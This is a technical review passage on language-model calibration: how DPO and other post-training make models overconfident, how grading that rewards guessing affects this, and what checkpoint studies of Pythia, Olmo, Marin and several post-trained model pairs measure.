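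$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_0(d)}.$$

The margin m measures how far training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, point out that the slope of the loss,

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m),$$

is negative at every finite margin. A wider margin therefore always lowers the loss. It falls from 0.693 when βm is 0 to 0.313 at 1 and 0.007 at 5, and never reaches zero. The pull does weaken, and at βm = 5 the slope is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value.

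Disagreement among judges would limit the margin m. If many judges compared the same two responses, c and d, and 70% preferred c, the average loss would be lowest at βm = ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 0.1, however, m would be 8.5, which multiplies the odds of c over d by about 4,800. A model that began by giving the two responses equal probability would end up giving c 99.98% of their combined probability, although 30% of judges preferred d. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference collapse" for a model whose preference for one response exceeds the judges'. The paper argues that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is right.

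If a dataset contains only one judgment of each pair, even that limit disappears. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO may converge to a model that always gives the same response, because dropping the separate reward model removes a source of regularization. It credits this point to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues), which proposes an alternative called IPO. IPO uses a quadratic loss that helps keep the new model's log-probability ratios close to the old model's.

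The inference from a wide margin to overconfidence is less certain than the formula itself. The margin compares whole responses, which may differ in tone or length but agree on the facts. It can also widen because the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the chosen one becomes no more likely.

Huang and colleagues tested the argument by training Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data and measuring token-probability confidence on 22,267 factual questions. ECE rose from 0.282 after one pass to 0.410 after ten, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. A version of DPO with a cap on the margin kept accuracy at 47.6% and made fewer errors with at least 95% confidence (1,480 against 2,137), but its ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363. If these models are overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. In that case, average confidence rose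 from about 76% to 84% with or without the cap, so the cap's lower ECE came from preserving accuracy, and the unlimited margin can't fully explain the rise in confidence. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in the gap between its top two tokens under standard DPO.

### Stated confidence

Suppose the model writes an answer a followed by a stated confidence s, and the reward depends only on whether a is right. The formula for the optimum becomes

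$$\pi^*(a, s) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta} \times \pi_0(s \mid a),$$

so π\*(s | a) = π₀(s | a). Training changes how often the model gives each answer, but not what confidence it states once it has given that answer.

Stated confidence can therefore stay calibrated while sampling-based confidence does not. If the model in the earlier example writes "70%" after its top answer and "30%" after the alternative, it will continue to do so after training. It will then give the top answer 99% of the time, state 70% confidence in it, and be right 70% of the time. Miscalibrated statements also persist, so a model that wrote "95%" after every answer will continue to. A model that keeps stating 70% for every answer goes from overconfident to underconfident if training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%.

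This holds at the exact optimum with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, every way of stating confidence earns the same reward, so nothing in the objective prevents drift. One plausible cause of drift is that an update raises the probability of a whole rewarded response, including any confidence stated in it. If "95%" appears more often in right responses than in wrong ones, the model may learn to write it more often in all its answers, because the same weights produce them.

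Training puts direct pressure on s only if the reward depends on s. Reward models that favor confident wording push s up, and rewards based on the Brier score push it towards calibration.

### Grading that favors guessing

Kalai and colleagues make a different argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

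They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error and to state this rule in the prompt. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. A model that answers only above the stated threshold, whatever the threshold is, has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration.

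The incentive affects the model in two ways. First, developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so a method that reduces guessing can appear to make a model worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show this on SimpleQA by having Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but the score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

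Reasoning RL can distort confidence more directly, because right-or-wrong grading is the training reward itself. If a model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise makes a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 says "I don't know" only 5% of the time. With a three-point penalty for errors, the guess would have an expected reward of −1.8, and the same training would make the model abstain almost every time.

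Telling a model about the penalty doesn't ensure that it abstains when it should. In the 2026 study, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores on SimpleQA when the prompt described a rule equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points. A negative score with a three-point penalty means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

Guessing and overconfidence are separate faults. A model that guesses a birthday and states 1% confidence is following the incentive to guess without being overconfident. The grading argument explains why post-trained models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't by itself imply a higher ECE on the answers they give.

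The errors themselves go back to pretraining. Kalai and colleagues derive the birthday result described earlier from a more general bound. They turn a base model into a classifier that labels a text valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on an equal mix of valid texts and random plausible errors. For any base model trained on error-free text,

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{\text{valid responses}}{\text{possible errors}} - \delta,$$

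where δ is the one-threshold calibration gap from the previous section. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the test texts and δ is close to zero, the model must produce errors at least 19% of the time.

A model that makes few errors on such questions must therefore have a large δ, and the 2026 paper concludes that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Here, calibration means calibration against the training text. A model that abstains on those questions departs from that text, but its confidence in the answers it does give can still match how often they are right.

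### How large the distortion is

The size of the effect depends on β and the scale of the rewards, so the formula doesn't give a typical value. In the example with answers at 70% and 30%, β would have to be about 1.6 to keep the top answer's probability from rising above 75%. But at that value, training could not double the odds of a response with reward 1 over one with reward 0. A penalty strong enough to protect calibration would therefore also prevent much of the improvement that developers train for.

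The other safeguard is to stop training when the KL divergence reaches a set limit. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping this way. In the two-answer example, stopping at 0.02 nats would leave the top answer at 79%. But complete certainty requires a divergence of only ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. In real training, changes in style, format and length also add to the divergence, so a limit on the total could still allow answers to become nearly certain.

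Whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones may depend on how it is measured. The formula preserves the order in the table, where 55%, 70% and 90% become 77%, 99.2% and 99.996%, so AUROC would not change if a researcher could read the exact probabilities. Estimates from samples are much coarser. If a researcher draws 50 samples at 99.2%, all of them agree about two thirds of the time, so many questions with 70% accuracy look the same as those with 90%.

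Measurements on released models fit this distinction. *Know When You're Wrong* measured confidence in five post-trained models from the probabilities they gave to answer labels, or to "Yes" or "No" when evaluating their own answers. These probabilities were miscalibrated, with average ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26, but still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81. Huang and colleagues used semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, for instruction-tuned ones. The studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a model's token probabilities may still be informative when its sampled answers no longer differ in meaning.

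## Measurements during pretraining and on base models

Researchers measure calibration at checkpoints saved during pretraining to find out when it appears. They also compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way.

### The Pythia models

Zhu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, and 154 checkpoints of each are public. The researchers compared the eight sizes, then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from step 256 to its last step, 143,000. They measured the ECE of token-probability confidence on three tasks:

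- **Next-token prediction:** the model predicts the token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on.
- **Fact completion:** the model predicts the first token of a name or other entity in a passage from Wikipedia.
- **MMLU:** the model sees five solved exam questions and answers a sixth with A, B, C or D.

On next-token prediction, models of every size had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest and largest differed little. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's ECE fell very early in training and then stayed low while its accuracy kept rising. A model can become calibrated before it becomes accurate because calibration requires little knowledge. For example, a model that has learned only that the most common token makes up 4% of all text could predict that token everywhere with a probability of 4%. It would be calibrated but wrong 96% of the time. *When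 Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also found that next-token ECE fell during pretraining in models trained on artificial grammars.

Model size and training time mattered more for fact completion. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, and checkpoints before step 1,000 were almost never right at any level of confidence.

The MMLU results are harder to interpret. All eight models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, yet ECE fell steadily as size increased. It also fell during the training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy barely rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more aware of their own limits, but these models may just spread probability more evenly across the answers. A model that gives its top answer 45% of the probability and is right 26% of the time has an ECE of at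 least 0.19. If it gives that answer 30%, the minimum drops to 0.04, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The larger models' confidence did shift to a lower and narrower range. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it doesn't show that users could rely on confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

At step 143,000 the MMLU error rose again. The researchers propose overfitting only as a hypothesis, since Pythia has no later checkpoints. Overfitting should also harm calibration on held-out text, but the next-token ECE stayed low to the end. When accuracy is near chance, a slightly stronger preference for one answer letter could produce the same rise. A single checkpoint of one model is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

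### Multiple-choice questions and P(True)

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested larger base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Its main test used every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large, varied collection of benchmarks. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size in almost all cases.

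These results required a prompt that listed the options with letters, so that the model didn't divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Adding five solved examples improved calibration further.

In this format the large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, but their expectation concerns sampling-based confidence in open answers, so this result doesn't contradict it. A model may repeat a misconception when it answers freely but give that misconception a reasonable probability when the correct answer is listed beside it.

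Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and even 20 solved examples didn't help. Its good calibration in the standard format therefore came partly from weighing the listed options against each other, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right. The model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, and was well calibrated there except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

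P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer in this format. A model's own answers are harder for it to judge than answers from a benchmark, because its mistakes are usually answers that it finds plausible. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without solved examples, but reasonably well calibrated with them. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the models could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent and the examples mainly showed them which probabilities to use. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers.

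Larger models were generally better at judging their own answers. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers overall. But the Brier score didn't improve with size on programming problems, because the smallest models almost always failed and could score well just by giving low confidence.

### Why size matters in some studies and not in others

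Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for sampling-based confidence. The difference in measure could easily explain this, but the task seems to matter too. Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities throughout, and model size made little difference to calibration on next-token prediction but a clear difference on facts and MMLU. Even a small model is trained extensively on continuing ordinary text. Lettered exams are a much smaller part of that text, and a model may need to be fairly large before it reliably connects a letter with the answer beside it.

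The tasks also differ in how a lack of knowledge affects calibration. On a four-option question, if the letters share all the probability, the top one has at least 25%, so a small model with an arbitrary preference for "B" will be overconfident. On an open question, a model with no relevant knowledge can give 50 different answers in 50 samples. Its confidence is then 2% and its accuracy is close to zero, so its calibration suffers little.

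The studies also differed in design, as Anthropic compared four sizes of one model family, while Nakkiran and colleagues pooled several families and used accuracy in place of size, which could hide a trend within a family. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG Bench tasks, so the two need not improve together.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found the same multiple-choice trend in post-trained models, whose ECE fell steadily with size on medical exam questions. This fits the explanation that the task matters, but a proper test would apply both measures to the same base models and questions.

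### Newer pretraining runs

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements, made on checkpoints of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and of Marin 8B, an open model trained on 12.7 trillion tokens. In early experiments, these base checkpoints were poor at stating their confidence when asked. The researchers instead used a search procedure to find ten likely answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities within each group. This estimates the same quantity as sampling-based confidence.

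On TriviaQA, the average calibration error was 0.069 for the smaller Olmo model and below 0.06 for the other two. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it was below 0.03 for all three. The Olmo averages cover four checkpoints, from 40% to 100% through the main pretraining stage. They don't show how the error changed during training, though the *Jeopardy!* average of below 0.03 means that no Olmo checkpoint had an error above 0.12 on those questions.

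Wang and colleagues fitted a correction to each model's confidence using only early checkpoints, which for Olmo came from the first 30% of pretraining, and applied it to the later ones. For the smaller Olmo model on TriviaQA, this cut the calibration error from 0.069 to below 0.02. The correction could work that well only if the later checkpoints were miscalibrated in much the same way as the early ones, so the relationship between confidence and accuracy seems to have changed little, even though accuracy rose from 59.5% to 65.6% between the 40% checkpoint and the last.

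It also means that pretraining did not make a simple correction that was available throughout. That is compatible with the theory, since a seven-point gap at 70% confidence adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss per question.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without keeping up with what a model learns. Between the 40% checkpoint and the last, the smaller Olmo model went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 trivia questions and from right to wrong on 226. Wang and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and assigned it to later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. This outdated confidence had a calibration error of 0.033, about half that of the later checkpoints' own confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its earlier, lower confidence may have been closer to its later, higher accuracy. However, the outdated confidence had a worse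 Brier score than the later checkpoints' own confidence (0.161 versus 0.140) and a lower AUROC (0.832 versus 0.884).

A stricter test used only questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. The smaller Olmo model was more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one about two thirds of the time. That is better than chance, so its confidence partly follows changes in its knowledge. But much of its high AUROC on the full test comes from questions that are easy or hard for every checkpoint.

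Wang and colleagues also trained small sets of added weights that let a checkpoint state its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Weights trained on the smaller Olmo model 10% of the way through pretraining still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the final checkpoint, while weights trained on the final checkpoint reached only 0.67 on the early one. Some of the internal signals that distinguish right answers from wrong ones thus seem to form early and persist, while others develop later.

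### Midtraining and learning-rate decay

The Olmo checkpoints in that study all come from before midtraining, so they miss the end of base training, when a model's abilities can change fastest. Developers usually finish base training by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes copying an 8-billion-parameter model at several points in pretraining and lowering the learning rate only in the copies. Benchmark scores rose rapidly each time, and rose sharply again when the developers lowered the rate in the main run after about 10 trillion tokens. The report doesn't describe how calibration changed.

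Marin 8B went through a similar jump. Its TriviaQA accuracy rose by only 1.4 points between 4.8 and 11.1 trillion tokens, then by 7.7 points over the next 1.3 trillion. The three checkpoints in its calibration average come from just before and after this jump. Their average error on the quiz-show questions was below 0.03, so each checkpoint's error must have been below 0.09. The jump therefore didn't cause severe miscalibration on those questions, but the average would not reveal a smaller change in either direction.

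Midtraining could disturb calibration more, because it changes accuracy by different amounts on different tasks. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained seven base models on about 27 billion more tokens, rich in mathematics, code and science. One of them, Granite 3.3 8B, improved from 56% to 74% on GSM8K but fell from 83% to 78% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. If the model had been calibrated on both tasks and its confidence had not changed, it would have become 18 points underconfident on GSM8K and five points overconfident on HellaSwag. Runwal and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. The gap between them widened in Llama, though not every model behaved the same way. A wider gap may help discrimination, but it doesn't show whether confidence matches accuracy.

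No published study appears to report calibration error before and after midtraining, or during learning-rate decay. The only detailed curve of calibration error over training for a model trained on ordinary text is still from 2023, for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The checkpoints needed to produce a new curve exist. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 12 checkpoints from Olmo 3's midtraining and nine from its long-context stage to study how models acquire language.

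Measuring those checkpoints would show when calibration changed, but not why. The data and the learning rate can change at the same time, and a single run can't separate their effects or show how much calibration would vary if the model were trained again. For a fairer test, researchers could start with two copies of one checkpoint, as the LLM-jp developers did. They could then lower the learning rate in both, continue one on the old data and the other on the midtraining data, and compare their calibration. The result might still depend on the data mixture, since *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and that the data can include code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions.

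## Released models compared before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 the same subset of MMLU questions and recorded the probability each version assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. ECE rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF with the PPO algorithm.

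### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI scored all four choices on every question, not just the model's top answer, which tends to make the ECE smaller. Suppose a model gives its top answer 90% of the probability and splits the rest equally, but its top answer is right on only 70% of the questions. The ECE of its top answers is 0.20, the gap between 90% and 70%. If all four choices count, the top answers make up only a quarter of the data. The other three quarters have a gap of 0.067, because each of those choices has a probability of 3.3% and is right 10% of the time. The average gap, and so the ECE, is 0.10. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 therefore probably reflects worse calibration than the same score would in a study that counted only top answers.

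The plots became the standard citation partly because GPT-4 was the leading model of its day and few people outside OpenAI had access to the base model needed to repeat the comparison. The multiple-choice format also gave a simple measure of confidence, and the difference was easy to see. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites the report for the claim that RLHF can make models miscalibrated by "collapsing" their output distributions.

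But the plots don't isolate RLHF. They compare the model before and after all of post-training, and OpenAI withheld the details of its data and training method. The caption gives neither the number of questions nor either version's accuracy on them. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference in calibration, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions elsewhere in the report. Still, the plots cover only one model, one benchmark and one kind of confidence.

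### Five pairs of models on factual questions

In a much larger comparison, Huang and colleagues tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, on 22,267 open-ended questions. Of these, 9,758 came from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Each model gave its most likely answer, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the model's confidence.

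In the table, an answer is "confident" if its confidence is at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts. Each cell shows the base model first and the post-trained model second.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 26% |
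| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. That ratio exaggerates the loss of calibration, because the post-trained models also gave two to four times as many confident answers, most of them right. The last column accounts for this by showing the share of confident answers that were wrong. If a model is calibrated, that share is at most about 5% for answers with at least 95% confidence. None of the five base models exceeds this limit, but all five post-trained models do.

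A user who accepted only confident answers from the post-trained Mistral-7B would still get a wrong one about a quarter of the time. Being stricter helps little, since accuracy rose only from 74.6% to 77.7% when Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of those answers.

Some of the increase in ECE comes from lower accuracy. The base Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was within two points of its 55% accuracy. If the post-trained model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 72%. On that assumption, confidence rose by 15 to 18 points while accuracy fell by ten, so the fall in accuracy accounts for more than a third of the increase in ECE.

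Confident errors were most common on moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia articles had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B named Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, with a confidence of 0.995. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and agreed that 493 were real mistakes, so faulty grading doesn't explain them.

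The paper's own numbers are less reliable. It reports 97 confident errors for the Mistral-7B base model in the main comparison but 63 in a breakdown by dataset. It also reports 186 for an earlier version of the model. Post-training multiplies Qwen3-8B's confident errors by 35 in the main comparison but by 10 in a later test of prompts.

The accuracies conflict more seriously. Post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42% in the main comparison, but the breakdown by dataset implies a rise from 36% to 48%. The other models in both sets of results show the same reversal. ECE gets much worse in both, so the finding that post-training worsens calibration seems reliable, but the exact ratios and the estimate of how much lower accuracy contributed are not reliable.

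### Stage by stage

Comparing base and finished models can't show which training stage made calibration worse. To find out, Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe for Llama-3.1-8B with public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reasoning RL. They asked the model all 22,267 questions at each stage. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is the share of confident answers that were wrong. After SFT, for example, that share is 1.16/(13.25 + 1.16), or 8.0%.

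| Stage checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| After reasoning RL | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

The model passes the 5% test before post-training and fails it after every later stage. The base model made 63 errors in about 1,500 confident answers, so its error rate is uncertain by about a percentage point in either direction. The later increases are too large to be chance variation in the questions, although another training run might give different results.

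The share of confident answers that are wrong rises by about four percentage points after SFT, three and a half after DPO and two after reasoning RL. The number of confident errors rises most after DPO, by 363, compared with 231 after reasoning RL and 195 after SFT. This is partly because DPO makes the model confident in many more answers.

The increase after SFT doesn't contradict the theory, because the fine-tuning data may not resemble obscure trivia. The prompts could also have contributed to the increase. In their other tests, Huang and colleagues gave base models two solved examples and gave post-trained models an instruction in chat format. If they did the same here, both the training and the prompt changed between the base model and the SFT model. The later steps compare models that all use the chat format, so they are better evidence of the effect of training.

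Reasoning RL has the smallest effect on the share of wrong answers, but it is the last training stage, and the same training might have a larger effect on a base model.

The stage comparison covers only the most confident answers, which are 7% of the total for the base model and 28% for the final one. Calibration among the other answers could have changed differently, and the comparison doesn't include ECE. Xiao and colleagues plotted ECE for a Tülu version of Llama-3.1-8B at the base, SFT and DPO stages and found significant overconfidence after DPO, but they didn't plot a reasoning RL stage.

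### How answer length can hide overconfidence

Huang and colleagues followed a second line of models, from Mistral-7B through SFT to Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then jumped to 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is probably due to longer answers rather than reduced overconfidence. The base model's answers averaged about three tokens, while the SFT model wrote full sentences, averaging about ten tokens when it was right and twelve when it was wrong.

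The geometric mean covers every token in the answer, including words such as "The" and "official" that the model could easily have replaced with others. Suppose an 11-token sentence has eight tokens with a probability of 0.99 and three with a probability of 0.75. Its confidence is

$$\left(0.99^{8} \times 0.75^{3}\right)^{1/11} \approx 0.92.$$

This answer wouldn't count as confident even if the model assigned the name in it a probability of 0.99. Only 0.4% of the SFT model's answers, right or wrong, reached the 0.95 threshold. At a lower threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

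The jump after DPO is equally hard to interpret, because Zephyr's answers averaged 29 tokens when right and 41 when wrong. A long answer can score above 0.95 only if the model gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, so the score depends heavily on how predictable the answer's phrasing is.

Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model strongly favors one way to begin. It fell from 3.15 nats in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. But full sentences often begin with a word like "The", so low entropy may reflect only a predictable opening, not confidence in the answer. The results for the Tülu 3 series are more reliable because its answers stayed short, averaging between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage. First-token entropy fell there too, from 3.63 nats in the base model to 2.82, 2.15 and finally 1.94 over the later stages.

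### Weights or chat format

Unlike base models, post-trained models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Some of the apparent damage to calibration could therefore come from the template rather than from changes to the model's weights.

Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the template from three post-trained models. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B, and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18. Removing the template therefore eliminated about half of the confident errors added by post-training in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The changed weights clearly matter, since the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models without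 the template, but these counts don't show that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, which is what the researchers conclude.

The test also gave the base and post-trained models different prompts. The paper describes the prompts as identical, but its appendix shows that the base models received an instruction and two solved examples, while the post-trained models received only the question. Kim and Kang found that giving only the question can greatly lower the measured confidence of a short answer. With the same examples, the post-trained models might have made more confident errors. A fair test would try both prompts on both versions of each model.

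Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran a cleaner test on MMLU. They gave the base and post-trained versions of six models the same plain prompt, then tested the post-trained versions again with their chat templates. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter. The table gives the ECE in each condition.

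| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, the new weights raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027. The weights account for about five sixths of the increase on these questions, although in Llama 3.1 8B the two contributed almost equally. Accuracy rose in every model, by 3.7 points on average with the plain prompt and another 1.1 with the template, so lower accuracy can't explain the higher ECE. In each family, the larger model was better calibrated after post-training than the smaller one.

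The template may matter less here than in the trivia test because a multiple-choice answer is always a single letter. On an open question, the template can also affect whether the model replies with just a name or a sentence, which changes the geometric mean.

Fifteen of the study's 18 reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that most of the tests used only 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. That is too few to be sure of the smallest differences, such as the increase from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B, but chance can't explain the largest ones.

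The second concerns the measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four choices, as in the GPT-4 plots, but their results look like scores for the top answer alone. With its template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy that gave every top answer a probability of 100% would have a Brier score of 0.42 on its top answers but only 0.21 averaged over all four choices. If the published figures cover only top answers, they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.007 and 0.074.

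### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then presented each of the four options in turn as a proposed answer and asked the models how likely it was to be correct. Post-trained models were again worse calibrated than base models. The average ECE of P(True) rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the post-trained models with their templates, and the average ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61.

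These errors are large partly because three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A model that stated 90% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.65. The theory doesn't cover stated confidence, so the base models' poor scores for stated percentages don't contradict it.

In a further experiment, the researchers placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. All six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal labels such as "high" (the abstract gives the largest effect as 26%). The difference reached 46 points for Qwen3 30B with verbal labels, but was under three points for Llama 3.1 70B with either stated percentages or verbal labels.

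Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". The models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers went through all four options, including those the models would have rejected. The bias therefore depends on where an answer appears in the conversation and doesn't require the model to have found it convincing. It helps explain why the chat format can make overconfidence worse, but not why post-trained models are overconfident on a plain prompt without turns.

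The placement of an answer affects the measurement of stated confidence. If a researcher shows a base model an answer as plain text and shows a chat model the same answer in the assistant's turn, some of the difference in their stated confidence will come from the placement, even if post-training changed nothing else.

### Agreement among samples

The studies above mostly measured a model's confidence in a single answer. If post-training makes a model repeat the same answer every time, drawing more samples won't reveal its uncertainty. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, which suggests that this happens. When they drew ten new samples for questions the model had confidently answered wrong, about 68% of the errors persisted, with the model giving the same wrong name again.

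But no table in the paper supports the 0.51 figure. The closest results are AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, and they cover only answers with a token-probability confidence of at least 0.95. That selection removes most of the answers on which samples would disagree, so a low AUROC is expected. If the 0.51 comes from a similar selection, it is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Token probabilities were still somewhat informative within this group, with AUROCs of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B.

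Cox and colleagues found a smaller drop when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They drew 12 answers per question and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of this measure was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, it was 0.778 for the base model and 0.681 for the chat model. Cox and colleagues describe these results as calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, so the results don't show that the chat model was overconfident.

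Part of the loss came from sensitivity to wording. Cox and colleagues repeated the test with two samples from each of six paraphrases of the question, instead of 12 samples from one version. The chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, while the base model's barely changed. This closed about half the gap between the two models. The chat model tends to give similar answers to one wording of a question but different answers when the wording changes, so repeated samples from a single prompt understate its uncertainty.

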